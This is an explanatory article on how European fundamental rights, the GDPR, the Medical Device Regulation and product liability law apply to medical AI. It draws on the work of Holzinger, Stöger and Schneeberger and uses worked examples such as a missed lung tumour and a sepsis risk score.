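# Holzinger, Stöger and Schneeberger on European Law and Medical AI

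## The authors, their papers and the European law they apply

Stöger, Schneeberger and Holzinger (2021), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that European fundamental rights apply to medical AI as law, not only as ethics. Medical AI is software, usually built on machine learning, that helps to diagnose, predict or treat disease. Machine-learning software derives its rules from past cases instead of having a programmer write them. The article appeared in November 2021 as a Viewpoint (an opinion piece) in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists.

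Until then, much of the European discussion of AI had relied on ethics guidelines. In April 2019, for example, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", with principles such as transparency and fairness. Developers could ignore these guidelines without breaking the law, whereas courts can enforce fundamental rights. The Commission had proposed a statute on AI in April 2021, but in the authors' view binding law already applied to medical AI.

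### A computer scientist and two lawyers

Andreas Holzinger is a computer scientist who works on explainable AI in medicine, meaning methods that let people see why a system produced its output. He worked at the Medical University of Graz and is now a professor at BOKU University in Vienna. His interest in the law predates the joint papers. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems for the medical domain?* (2017), Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues named legal and privacy concerns as "a huge motivation" for their research. They expected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, to make opaque models "difficult to use in business" from May 2018.

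That was a legal prediction by four scientists. The GDPR contains no ban on opaque models, so the prediction depended on the meaning of a few phrases in the regulation, which computer science has no method for settling. The answer also matters for design, because an engineer can build several kinds of explanation, at different costs, and needs to know which of them, if any, the law requires.

Karl Stöger specialises in medical and administrative law. His *Curriculum vitae* from the University of Vienna lists a treatise on the law of hospitals, a professorship at the University of Graz from October 2009, and the Chair of Medical Law in Vienna from October 2020. He was therefore in Graz when the first joint paper came out and in Vienna by the time of the Viewpoint.

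David Schneeberger is a lawyer whose publications range from archaeology to the law of machine learning. The Viewpoint lists him, like Stöger, at the University of Vienna; a 2023 paper lists him at the Medical University of Graz. He wrote his doctoral thesis for the law faculty of the University of Graz, on whether public authorities can use machine learning and still meet their duty to give reasons for decisions. Stöger, who had already co-authored three papers with him, praised the thesis for its technical grasp in his report as first examiner, *Dissertationsgutachten* (2023). He also agreed with its complaint that legal writing often treats AI as one abstract, monolithic thing. That complaint shows what the two lawyers had to gain from working with a computer scientist.

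Four papers matter most here:

- **August 2020.** Schneeberger, Stöger and Holzinger (2020), in *The European Legal Framework for Medical AI*, surveyed the existing law for CD-MAKE, a conference on machine learning. This is "the 2020 chapter".
- **November 2021.** Stöger, Schneeberger and Holzinger published the Viewpoint.
- **September 2022 online, March 2023 in print.** Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, sorted explanations of AI systems into types. Stöger, Schneeberger and Holzinger all signed, alongside Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Chiara Natali.
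- **2023.** Schneeberger, Röttger, Cabitza, Campagner, Plass, Müller and Holzinger wrote "The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)", on the confusion of terms in ethics, law and technical standards. This is "the 2023 paper", and Stöger did not sign it.

The three have since published separately on related questions. Schneeberger and five others wrote *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Austrian ministry responsible for health and consumer protection, which analysed the right to an explanation in the EU's new AI Act. Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) discussed human supervision of AI in *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*

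### The layers of law around a patient

Most of the law that applies to medical AI was written for other purposes. It is layered, with two catalogues of rights at the top.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) gives patients rights to dignity, free and informed consent in medicine, data protection and equal treatment, among others. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. It outranks ordinary EU legislation. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down an entire directive on the storage of telephone and internet data because it violated the Charter.

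The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. A patient whose national courts fail to protect a Convention right, such as respect for private life, can bring a complaint against the state before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

Below these two stands the legislation that hospitals and manufacturers deal with from day to day:

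- **The GDPR** lets patients find out what a hospital or company does with their data, and restricts decisions about them that a machine takes alone. Meszaros, Minari and Huys found that these restrictions on automated decisions matter mainly in healthcare services, because medical research less often leads to a direct decision about an individual.
- **The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR)** protect patients from unsafe products by requiring manufacturers to show that a device is safe and works, and to keep monitoring it after sale. The IVDR covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue; the MDR covers most other devices, including software with a medical purpose.
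- **Product liability law** lets a patient whom a defective product has injured claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.
- **National malpractice law** lets a patient claim compensation from a doctor or hospital whose care fell below the professional standard.
- **The AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to protect patients from badly designed or badly supervised AI by imposing strict requirements on "high-risk" systems.

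How much the AI Act adds to existing law was disputed from the start. A month after the Commission proposed the Act, COCIR, the trade association of Europe's radiology, electromedical and health IT industry, published *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021). COCIR argued that the MDR and IVDR, combined with the GDPR, already contained requirements that keep medical AI safe throughout its lifetime. It speaks for companies that would have to comply with any further statute, so its view calls for some caution, but the Viewpoint also starts from the premise that existing law already covered medical AI. Djeffal, Mehl and Müller later described the Act in *The EU AI Act's Impacts on Digital Health* as going beyond the boundaries of both the MDR and the GDPR.

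The Act has been in force since August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. Hospes and colleagues explain that it sorts systems by the risk they pose to safety, health and fundamental rights, and that it set different starting dates for different obligations, from six to 36 months after entry into force. A system can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use (Annex III).

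National law still governs many questions. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) notes that Austria's statute on the medical profession reserves the core decisions on diagnosis and treatment to licensed physicians. An AI system in Austria may therefore assist a doctor but not replace one, regardless of what EU law would allow.

The layers of law also differ in the explanations they require. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined fiduciary duties, data protection, product safety and liability, and derived separate requirements for explanation methods from each. They thought that attention to the AI Act had left these fields underexplored.

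### Regulations, directives and recitals

The GDPR, the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act are all regulations. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so patients in Vienna and Lisbon rely on the same text. EU product liability law takes the form of a directive, which sets a result and leaves each state to reach it through its own statute. Austria implemented the original 1985 directive through its *Produkthaftungsgesetz*, and an injured patient in Austria sues under that statute.

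The difference is a little smaller in practice, because the GDPR, although a regulation, allows member states to add conditions on the use of health data.

Regulations and directives open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain what they want to achieve. Only the articles that follow create rights and duties. A judge may use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, but may not enforce a right that appears only in a recital.

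Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by automated means. Article 22, which governs automated decisions, contains no such wording, and legal scholars have disagreed for years about what follows from this. In his thesis, Schneeberger gave the wording of the articles priority over the recitals. Stöger judged that the thesis showed quite convincingly that Article 22 cannot serve as a comprehensive basis for a right to have an individual machine-learning decision explained. Schneeberger nonetheless found that Article 22 creates a strong practical need for explainable systems, because hardly any other machine-learning systems could meet its conditions. Holzinger's 2017 prediction was therefore partly right, because the article puts pressure on those who use opaque models, even if it does not give every affected person a right to an explanation.

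### Black boxes and two kinds of explanation

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The cause may be technical, because millions of learned numbers interact in ways nobody can trace, or legal, because a manufacturer protects the model as a trade secret. Doctors and officials are also black boxes in a sense, since nobody can inspect their thoughts. The law has long dealt with that by making them state reasons, and Schneeberger begins the thesis by asking whether controls designed for human decision-makers carry over to machine learning.

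Explainability is the degree to which people can be given the reasons for a system's output. The law has no settled definition of it, and much of the legal argument depends on the distinction between local and global explanations.

A hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score across all 20,000 patients in its records is 0.12. One patient, aged 34, scores 0.82. The first column of numbers below shows how far each factor moved this patient's score up or down from the average. The second shows how far that factor moves a score on average across all patients, ignoring direction.

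| Factor | Effect on this patient's score | Average size of effect, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate in the blood (high) | +0.30 | 0.03 |
| Blood pressure (low) | +0.21 | 0.03 |
| Chemotherapy in the past three weeks (yes) | +0.13 | 0.01 |
| Breathing rate (fast) | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| Age (34) | −0.04 | 0.05 |

The first column is a local explanation, which shows why the system gave one particular output. Its entries sum to that output, 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.13 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.82. The second column is a global explanation, which shows how the system works in general, here by listing the factors that have the most weight.

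The factors rank quite differently in the two columns. Age matters most across all patients, yet it slightly lowered this patient's score. Chemotherapy has little effect overall, because few patients have had it recently, but it accounts for 0.13 of this score. Suppose the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples. With the local explanation, the patient or the doctor could see that the score depends heavily on the lactate value and ask for a new test. The global explanation would give them no reason to check that value. It is more useful to a hospital or a regulator that wants to know whether the model relies on sensible factors. It would show, for instance, if the model gave great weight to which ward a patient was in.

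Cabitza and colleagues distinguish between what needs explaining (the explanandum), the information that explains it (the explanantia), and the relationship between the two. In the example, the explanandum is the score of 0.82 in the first column and the model as a whole in the second. If a legal text requires "an explanation" without specifying the explanandum, a developer can supply either column.

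They also distinguish epistemological and psychological perspectives on the quality of an explanation. Roughly, the first concerns whether it describes the model accurately and the second whether it means something to the patient, and an explanation can meet one standard but fail the other. Lawyers have particular reason to fear explanations that satisfy the patient but misdescribe the model. In his thesis, Schneeberger separates an explanation from a justification and, drawing on German legal scholarship, insists that official reasons must be the true ones and not a façade. Many explanation tools approximate what a black box did after the fact, and their output may seem closer to the real reasons than it is.

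### The White Paper of February 2020

The collaboration began as European AI policy was moving from guidelines to legislation. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that sets out plans for consultation and has no legal force. It also published an accompanying report on safety and liability, covering AI, robotics and connected devices. The White Paper described a "European approach" under which AI should be "grounded in our values and fundamental rights", and announced legislation for high-risk uses.

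Under the White Paper's proposed test, an application would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use carried significant risk. Healthcare was one of the listed sectors, but in the White Paper's own example, a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not usually be serious enough to justify new legislation. Schneeberger and colleagues still expected the coming rules to cover most medical AI applications.

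They presented the 2020 chapter that August, eight months before the first draft of the AI Act, so they worked mainly with existing law. They began with fundamental rights, which they treated as "clear guidelines" for the rest, and then covered data protection, product approval and liability. They also examined the amendments then under discussion for product approval and liability.

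## Device approval and liability: the 2020 analysis and the law since

When Schneeberger and colleagues presented their 2020 chapter, the laws on approving medical devices and compensating injured patients were both about to change. They described "problems and ambiguities" in how existing law dealt with AI, and expected the planned amendments to fundamentally influence how Europe would use AI in medicine. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) did not yet apply, because the EU had postponed it by a year, to May 2021, during the pandemic.

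Palmieri (2024), in *The Renewed EU Legal Framework for Medical AI*, built on the chapter's description of the general framework and still regarded the MDR as the "main co-regulator" of medical AI alongside the AI Act. Liability law has changed more, with a new directive replacing the 1985 one from 9 December 2026.

### How software becomes a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends for it. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan is a device. Tandem Health, which sells software for clinical notes and so has an interest in the answer, puts tools that only transcribe notes in a different category. Software can be a device even if it only processes data and does not act on the patient's body, as the Court of Justice held in 2017 for a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous interactions.

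A device needs a CE mark before it can go on the market. As *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* explains, the manufacturer may affix the mark only if the device meets the essential safety and performance requirements and has passed a conformity assessment. For most devices in class I, the lowest risk class, the manufacturer carries out this assessment alone. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private testing companies, that member states have authorised to check devices.

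Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, but moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A program that looks for tumours therefore always needs assessment by a notified body, and its manufacturer would struggle to argue for class IIa. Earlier law had left much software in class I, so the MDR brought outside checks to many products for the first time. Palmieri was more concerned about software that counts as minimal risk under the AI Act, which general product safety and cybersecurity rules have to cover.

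### Models that keep learning

A notified body assesses a device as it stands at the time. That works for a "locked" model, which gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. A model that keeps learning from a hospital's scans soon differs from the one the notified body assessed.

Suppose such a model found 92 of every 100 tumours in the study that supported its approval. After a year of further learning in two hospitals, one version may find 95 and the other 85, and no notified body has examined either. Missed tumours can also make the model decline further. If it learns from radiologists' reports, and a radiologist relying on it misses a tumour, that scan enters the training data labelled as healthy.

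The MDR requires manufacturers to seek new approval for significant changes, which suits occasional, planned updates. For learning models, the US Food and Drug Administration suggested in 2019 that manufacturers instead describe in advance how the model may change and how they will test each change. The regulator would review this plan together with the device. Similarly, the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider has determined and documented in advance. This works for retraining within known limits, but it is much less useful if nobody can predict what the model will learn.

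### The missed tumour: suing the doctor or the hospital

Approval does not determine who pays when a device fails. Suppose a hospital in Graz uses a CE-marked AI system to read chest scans. The system misses a small tumour in a patient's left lung. The radiologist relies on the result, and the patient goes home. Ten months later another doctor finds the tumour, which has spread.

To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the radiologist was at fault and that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented at least some of the harm. MedTech Europe, the European trade association for medical technology, considered a similar case, a false negative in imaging, in *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* (2022). It thought a doctor could be liable for failing to check whether the system's result was plausible, and a hospital for failing to train its staff or to provide the necessary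 updates and maintenance.

Much then depends on how visible the tumour was. If a competent radiologist would have seen it without help, this one was careless to trust the system, and the claim should succeed. If hardly any radiologist would have seen it, the claim will probably fail. Missing such a tumour is not careless just because the hospital may have bought the system to catch it. The radiologist had no reason to doubt the result and, with a black box, could check it only by reading the scan again.

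The standard of care may also shift. MedTech Europe expected it to as AI systems become part of normal practice, and mentioned potential liability for hospitals that fail to adopt AI that improves care. If it does, a radiologist who wrongly overrules a system could be in a worse legal position than one who wrongly follows it.

Explainability can help the doctor or the patient here. Suppose the system had shown which parts of the scan it used and that it had disregarded the lower left lung because the patient moved. This local explanation would have given the radiologist a good reason to look again. A radiologist who ignored it would have a much weaker defence than one who saw only the words "no finding". An explanation that misdescribes the model could instead give the doctor a respectable reason to trust a wrong result.

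### Suing the manufacturer under the 1985 directive

A claim against the manufacturer does not depend on fault. Under the Austrian statute (JUSLINE, *§ 1 PHG Haftung*), the patient can also claim against a company that imported the product into the European Economic Area. The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The CE mark is evidence that the manufacturer followed the rules, but it does not rule out a defect.

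A product liability claim may fail if the software does not count as a "product". The 1985 directive covers movable things and electricity, and the Austrian statute specifies movable *physical* things and energy. Software inside a scanner is part of a physical product, but lawyers disagreed about whether software that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet counts as one.

A 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice gave manufacturers a further argument. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. A software company could argue that "no finding" is also just advice. The patient could reply that the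 failure was in the program, which is the tool that produces the advice.

If the software is a product, the patient must show that it was defective. According to JUSLINE's *§ 5 PHG Fehler*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and when it went on the market. A later, better product does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so the patient cannot prove a defect merely by showing that a newer version of the software reads the scan correctly.

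Error rates make this harder. Suppose the manufacturer states in the instructions that the system finds 94% of tumours. A department that sees 500 tumours a year should expect it to miss 30, and the manufacturer will say that this patient's tumour was one of them. The patient needs to show a pattern, for example that the system finds only 70% of small tumours close to the heart and that the manufacturer gave no warning of this. Usually only the manufacturer has these figures. A global explanation of the model might reveal the weakness, and a local explanation might show that it affected this scan, but the patient may have neither if the model is a black box.

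Courts could already make defect and causation a little easier to prove. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer both from serious, specific and consistent indirect evidence, but not to presume causation automatically whenever certain facts were present.

Even a patient who proves all this can lose to the development risk defence. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of marketing was not enough to discover the defect. The maker of a black box might argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure. That argument seems weak if testing on enough small tumours near the heart would have exposed the failure, but stronger if the cause was a rare combination of features that no test set contained. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put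 the product on the market, which may well be true of a model that kept learning in the hospital.

### The same case under the 2024 directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released on that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's official journal, corrected the date in May (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026).

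The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The German government explained in its bill to the Bundestag that software had become important as a product in its own right, as well as a means of controlling other products. Information as such is still not a product, but the maker of a diagnostic program can no longer argue that the program isn't a product because it is intangible.

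Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it holds. In the tumour case, this could include test results for each type of tumour, the system's log for this scan and complaints from other hospitals. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. A file with millions of model parameters would hardly meet that requirement, so the manufacturer may in practice have to explain its system to the court.

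A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the patient shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A missed tumour is probably not an obvious malfunction, since every such system misses some. The patient has better prospects under a separate rule for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is *likely*, and the court must then presume it. The recitals list innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of this complexity. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

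Gerhard Wagner, who assessed the German bill for the Bundestag, lists a more dynamic concept of defect as one of the directive's innovations. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that still controls the software is also liable for defects caused by a later update or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The manufacturer can therefore no longer defend a learning model simply by proving that it was sound when sold.

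The development risk defence remains available, although member states may restrict it under certain conditions. In 2019, an expert group advised the Commission to exclude it for emerging digital technologies.

Some patients will still receive no compensation. If the system performs as its manufacturer described, the manufacturer has met every safety requirement and the doctor had no reason for doubt, there may be neither a defect nor any fault. Patients of human radiologists can also go uncompensated, because a claim over a missed tumour succeeds only if the radiologist was careless, and many missed tumours involve no carelessness. The gap in protection arises when a system misses a tumour that any competent specialist would have seen, and the manufacturer points to its published error rate. Courts could close much of this gap by holding that patients may expect a diagnostic system to find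 what a competent specialist would find.

### Austria misses its preparation time

Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. The Bundestag passed Germany's new act on 8 October. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* describes evidence and disclosure rules that ease the burden on claimants, and a wider range of possible defendants, including online marketplaces.

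Austria is behind in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Ministry of Justice had sent parliament a draft on 23 October and that consultation had closed on 12 November. Parliament's website still showed no government bill. The draft would replace the 1988 statute entirely. Januschewsky, a communications consultant about to release an app, advises developers to act as if the new law already applied, since the directive leaves Austria little discretion.

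The delay could matter a great deal to a patient, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria legislates, the patient must sue under the old statute. Austrian courts have to interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as its wording permits, but the word "physical" leaves little room for this. The patient might instead have to claim compensation from the Austrian state for transposing the directive late.

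Despite the new statute, the old rules still apply to any system that entered the market before 9 December 2026, unless it is substantially modified later. Hospitals keep software for years, so courts will still decide many missed-tumour cases under the law that Schneeberger and colleagues analysed in 2020.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new directive does not change the patient's claim against the doctor or hospital. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a relevant fault and the system's output if the claimant proved the fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage.

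In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. According to the proposal's recitals, it did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only advised a human who then made the decision, because causation would be no harder to prove there than without AI. A radiologist who relies on a scan result is one such case, so the withdrawal matters less for the patient in Graz than for patients harmed by systems that act without a doctor's review, or for claims that a manufacturer or hospital was careless before the system produced its output.

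### The industry's case against new rules

In August 2022, a month before the Commission made its proposals, MedTech Europe argued that the existing liability regimes were "well equipped to respond to the specific characteristics of AI technology". It said that patients could already rely on contract law, fault-based claims and strict product liability, and that new rules should not undermine legal certainty or place an undue burden on one group.

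German manufacturers were still worried in 2026, after the EU had adopted the directive. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, warned in a presentation of a significant rise in mass claims. It attributed part of the risk to Germany's new representative actions and to investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. Neither comes from the directive, and the warning is a forecast about rules that no court has yet applied.

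MedTech Europe is right that a patient has several possible defendants, but its paper does much less to show how the patient could prove a claim against any of them, which is the main difficulty in the tumour case. The manufacturer knows how often the system misses small tumours near the heart, while the patient has only a single scan and its wrong result. This is a good reason to make the manufacturer disclose its figures, and to presume a defect if it refuses.

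The industry's stronger argument is that disclosure can put trade secrets at risk and that a manufacturer has to pay for lawyers and experts even when it did nothing wrong. The requirement that a claim be plausible should stop some weak cases, but how many will depend on how strictly national courts apply it. Manufacturers can also reduce the risk by keeping good logs and testing their systems on each type of tumour. They would need these records anyway to rebut a presumption.

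## Fundamental rights and the patient's claim to an explanation

Liability law compensates a patient after something has gone wrong. The Viewpoint *Medical Artificial Intelligence* deals with rights that the patient has from the start. It argues that medical AI can severely affect a person's bodily and mental integrity, which fundamental rights protect, and that these rights are therefore law that guides how companies develop medical AI and how hospitals use it.

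Article 3 of the Charter protects physical and mental integrity and, in medicine, requires the free and informed consent of the person concerned. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable. German-speaking lawyers often read dignity as a ban on treating people as mere objects, which is an argument against leaving a grave medical decision entirely to a machine. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data.

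Article 21 prohibits discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Care*, an essay on EU law, describes discrimination on several grounds at once as a persistent problem in health care and identifies socioeconomic status as the key intersecting ground. A model that learns from past treatment can repeat this discrimination even if its developer removes ethnicity and income from the data, because a postcode may indicate both. BMJ's *Conspicuous by its absence* (2021) gave the example of racial bias in an algorithm leading to a wrong diagnosis.

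### What a patient must know before consenting

A doctor normally has to tell the patient about the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Austria makes treatment without consent a criminal offence. These duties come mostly from national law. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on automated medical decisions, all member states protect patients' autonomy, medical data and physical integrity, but their health laws are not necessarily adapted to algorithms.

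Ursin and Timmermann's *Ebenen der Explizierbarkeit für medizinische künstliche Intelligenz* uses diagnostic systems in radiology to distinguish four levels of information for informed consent. A patient might learn that the doctor used an AI system, how such systems work in general, how this one works, or why it produced this output. Chambers notes that healthcare providers in Austria must inform patients when AI contributes to their care, especially if it influences diagnosis or treatment. This duty covers the first level but leaves open how much more the doctor has to say.

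BMJ's article argued that opaque algorithms make it difficult to give patients the information they need for consent. One objection is that patients have consented to general anaesthesia for well over a century, although nobody fully understands how it works. Patients rely on evidence about its risks and benefits, and a hospital can provide the same kind of evidence about an opaque algorithm. The comparison is fair for general risks. But a diagnostic system's output is also a claim about one patient, who may know something that refutes it, such as a recent illness missing from the records. Without the reasons for the output, the patient cannot tell that this information matters.

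A surgeon who has examined the scan and reached the same conclusion as the system can give the patient ordinary medical reasons, but one who is relying only on the output should say so, because a sensible patient might then want a second opinion. More technical detail would often be useless to the patient. Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality* reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty understanding health information, and warns that detail about algorithms tends to overload patients.

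### Choosing between two lawful designs

Suppose a hospital can buy one of two systems for detecting sepsis. The first finds 88 of every 100 cases and shows how it reached each result. The second finds 94 but is a black box. Autonomy and informed consent favour the first system, while the rights to life and to health care favour the second because it would miss fewer cases.

The Charter does not rank these rights. Any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. Proportionality depends on facts outside the Charter, such as how doctors use a system's reasons. The first system's real advantage may be larger than the test figures suggest if doctors use its reasons to catch some of its errors, but the reasons are worth much less if doctors simply accept whatever either system reports. Healthcare in Europe cites research in which wrong AI suggestions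 drew clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis regardless of their experience.

Fundamental rights settle other questions more easily. A hospital may not treat a competent adult against their will, even if a model recommends it. A public health service could hardly defend using a system on women if it works well only for men. The 2020 chapter called fundamental rights "clear guidelines", and they are fairly clear about such limits, but they help an engineer much less in choosing between two designs that both respect those limits.

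### Whom the rights bind

The Charter binds EU institutions and member states, and a private company that develops diagnostic software is neither. The Court of Justice has let individuals rely on a few Charter rights directly against private parties. In 2018 it did so for a job applicant who alleged religious discrimination by a church charity, and for workers who claimed paid annual leave. Patients may not be able to rely on the right to integrity in this way against a software company.

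The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, but it also obliges them to protect people from others. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because doctors had not properly informed a patient about the risks of a procedure that left her unable to have children. A state that let hospitals use medical AI without any rules on consent could lose a similar case, though the patient would be suing the state and not the developer.

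Fundamental rights reach private companies mainly through legislation. The GDPR, the MDR and national laws based on EU directives bind these companies, and courts interpret this legislation in the light of fundamental rights. For example, two EU directives prohibit discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in access to services, including those of private clinics, but no comparable directive covers age or disability outside employment. The Viewpoint's claim that fundamental rights apply as law is therefore correct, but gaps in the legislation limit the protection they give against private developers.

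### Correcting the training data

Developers can breach these statutes well before a patient encounters the system. "Legal aspects of data cleansing in medical AI", a 2021 article by Stöger, Schneeberger, Peter Kieseberg and Holzinger in *Computer Law & Security Review*, examines one stage at which this can happen. Data cleansing means finding errors, duplicates and gaps in data and then correcting or removing them.

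The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for personal data to keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to be able to demonstrate this. Patients can enforce this requirement through their right to rectification. Yet Dimitrova, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the rights of access and rectification, considers the meaning of "accuracy" underexplored. Accuracy is difficult to define in medicine, for example, because a radiologist's mistaken entry of "no tumour" accurately records the radiologist's opinion but is an inaccurate label for training a model. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A hospital may therefore have to keep the entry in the patient's file and correct it in the training set.

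Removing data carries legal risks too. Suppose a developer has 10,000 patient records, 1,000 of them from a clinic for people without health insurance. A blood test is missing from 40% of the clinic's records and 5% of the others. If the developer deletes every incomplete record, 600 of the clinic's records and 8,550 of the others remain, and the clinic's share falls from 10% to 6.6%. The model will then learn less about patients whom medicine already serves badly. A manufacturer also cannot properly show under the MDR that its device works if the test data exclude difficult cases.

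It is less clear what happens to a model already trained on a wrong record. Correcting the record does not change the model. Retraining a large model over one patient's blood pressure would usually be disproportionate, but the case for retraining is much stronger if the error affects a whole ward.

### Decisions by machine alone

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions come closest to giving patients a claim to an explanation. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such a decision, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

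There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Health data are subject to a further restriction. A solely automated decision may use them only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Hospitals normally process health data under a separate GDPR provision for medical care, which does not satisfy this restriction. A private clinic therefore cannot justify fully automated triage by its contract with the patient alone.

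Articles 13 to 15 also require an organisation to inform people. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require it to disclose any automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

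### The dispute over "the logic involved"

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so the information they require can only concern how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues concluded that it requires the same general information, even if the person asks after the decision. They called the right to this information a "right to be informed".

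Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that the word "explanation" mattered less than the purpose of the information. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and help that person exercise other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that a system can be cleanly separated from its decisions, because someone who really understands how a model works and knows their own data can work out why it reached its result.

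That last argument is convincing for a short scoring formula but weak for a model with millions of parameters, because a patient may learn almost nothing about their own case from a general description of the model.

In their 2023 paper, written while SCHUFA was pending, Schneeberger, Holzinger and five co-authors considered whether the GDPR requires a global or a local explanation. In his March 2023 opinion advising the Court in that case, Advocate General Pikamäe wrote that people should receive general information on the factors and "their weighting at an aggregated level", which describes a global explanation. He also called for reasons "that led to a certain result", which sounds local. The authors pointed out the contradiction and thought it more likely that the Court would settle on a general explanation based on aggregated factors.

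### The ten-euro phone contract

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice decided that a credit score could itself be an automated decision, but left open what an explanation of it must contain. An administrative court in Vienna had a case that raised this question, and in January 2024 it told the Court of Justice that it still needed an answer.

A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent the customer a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after.

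The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or an account of every computational step would not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The headline of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to an explanation of how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her".

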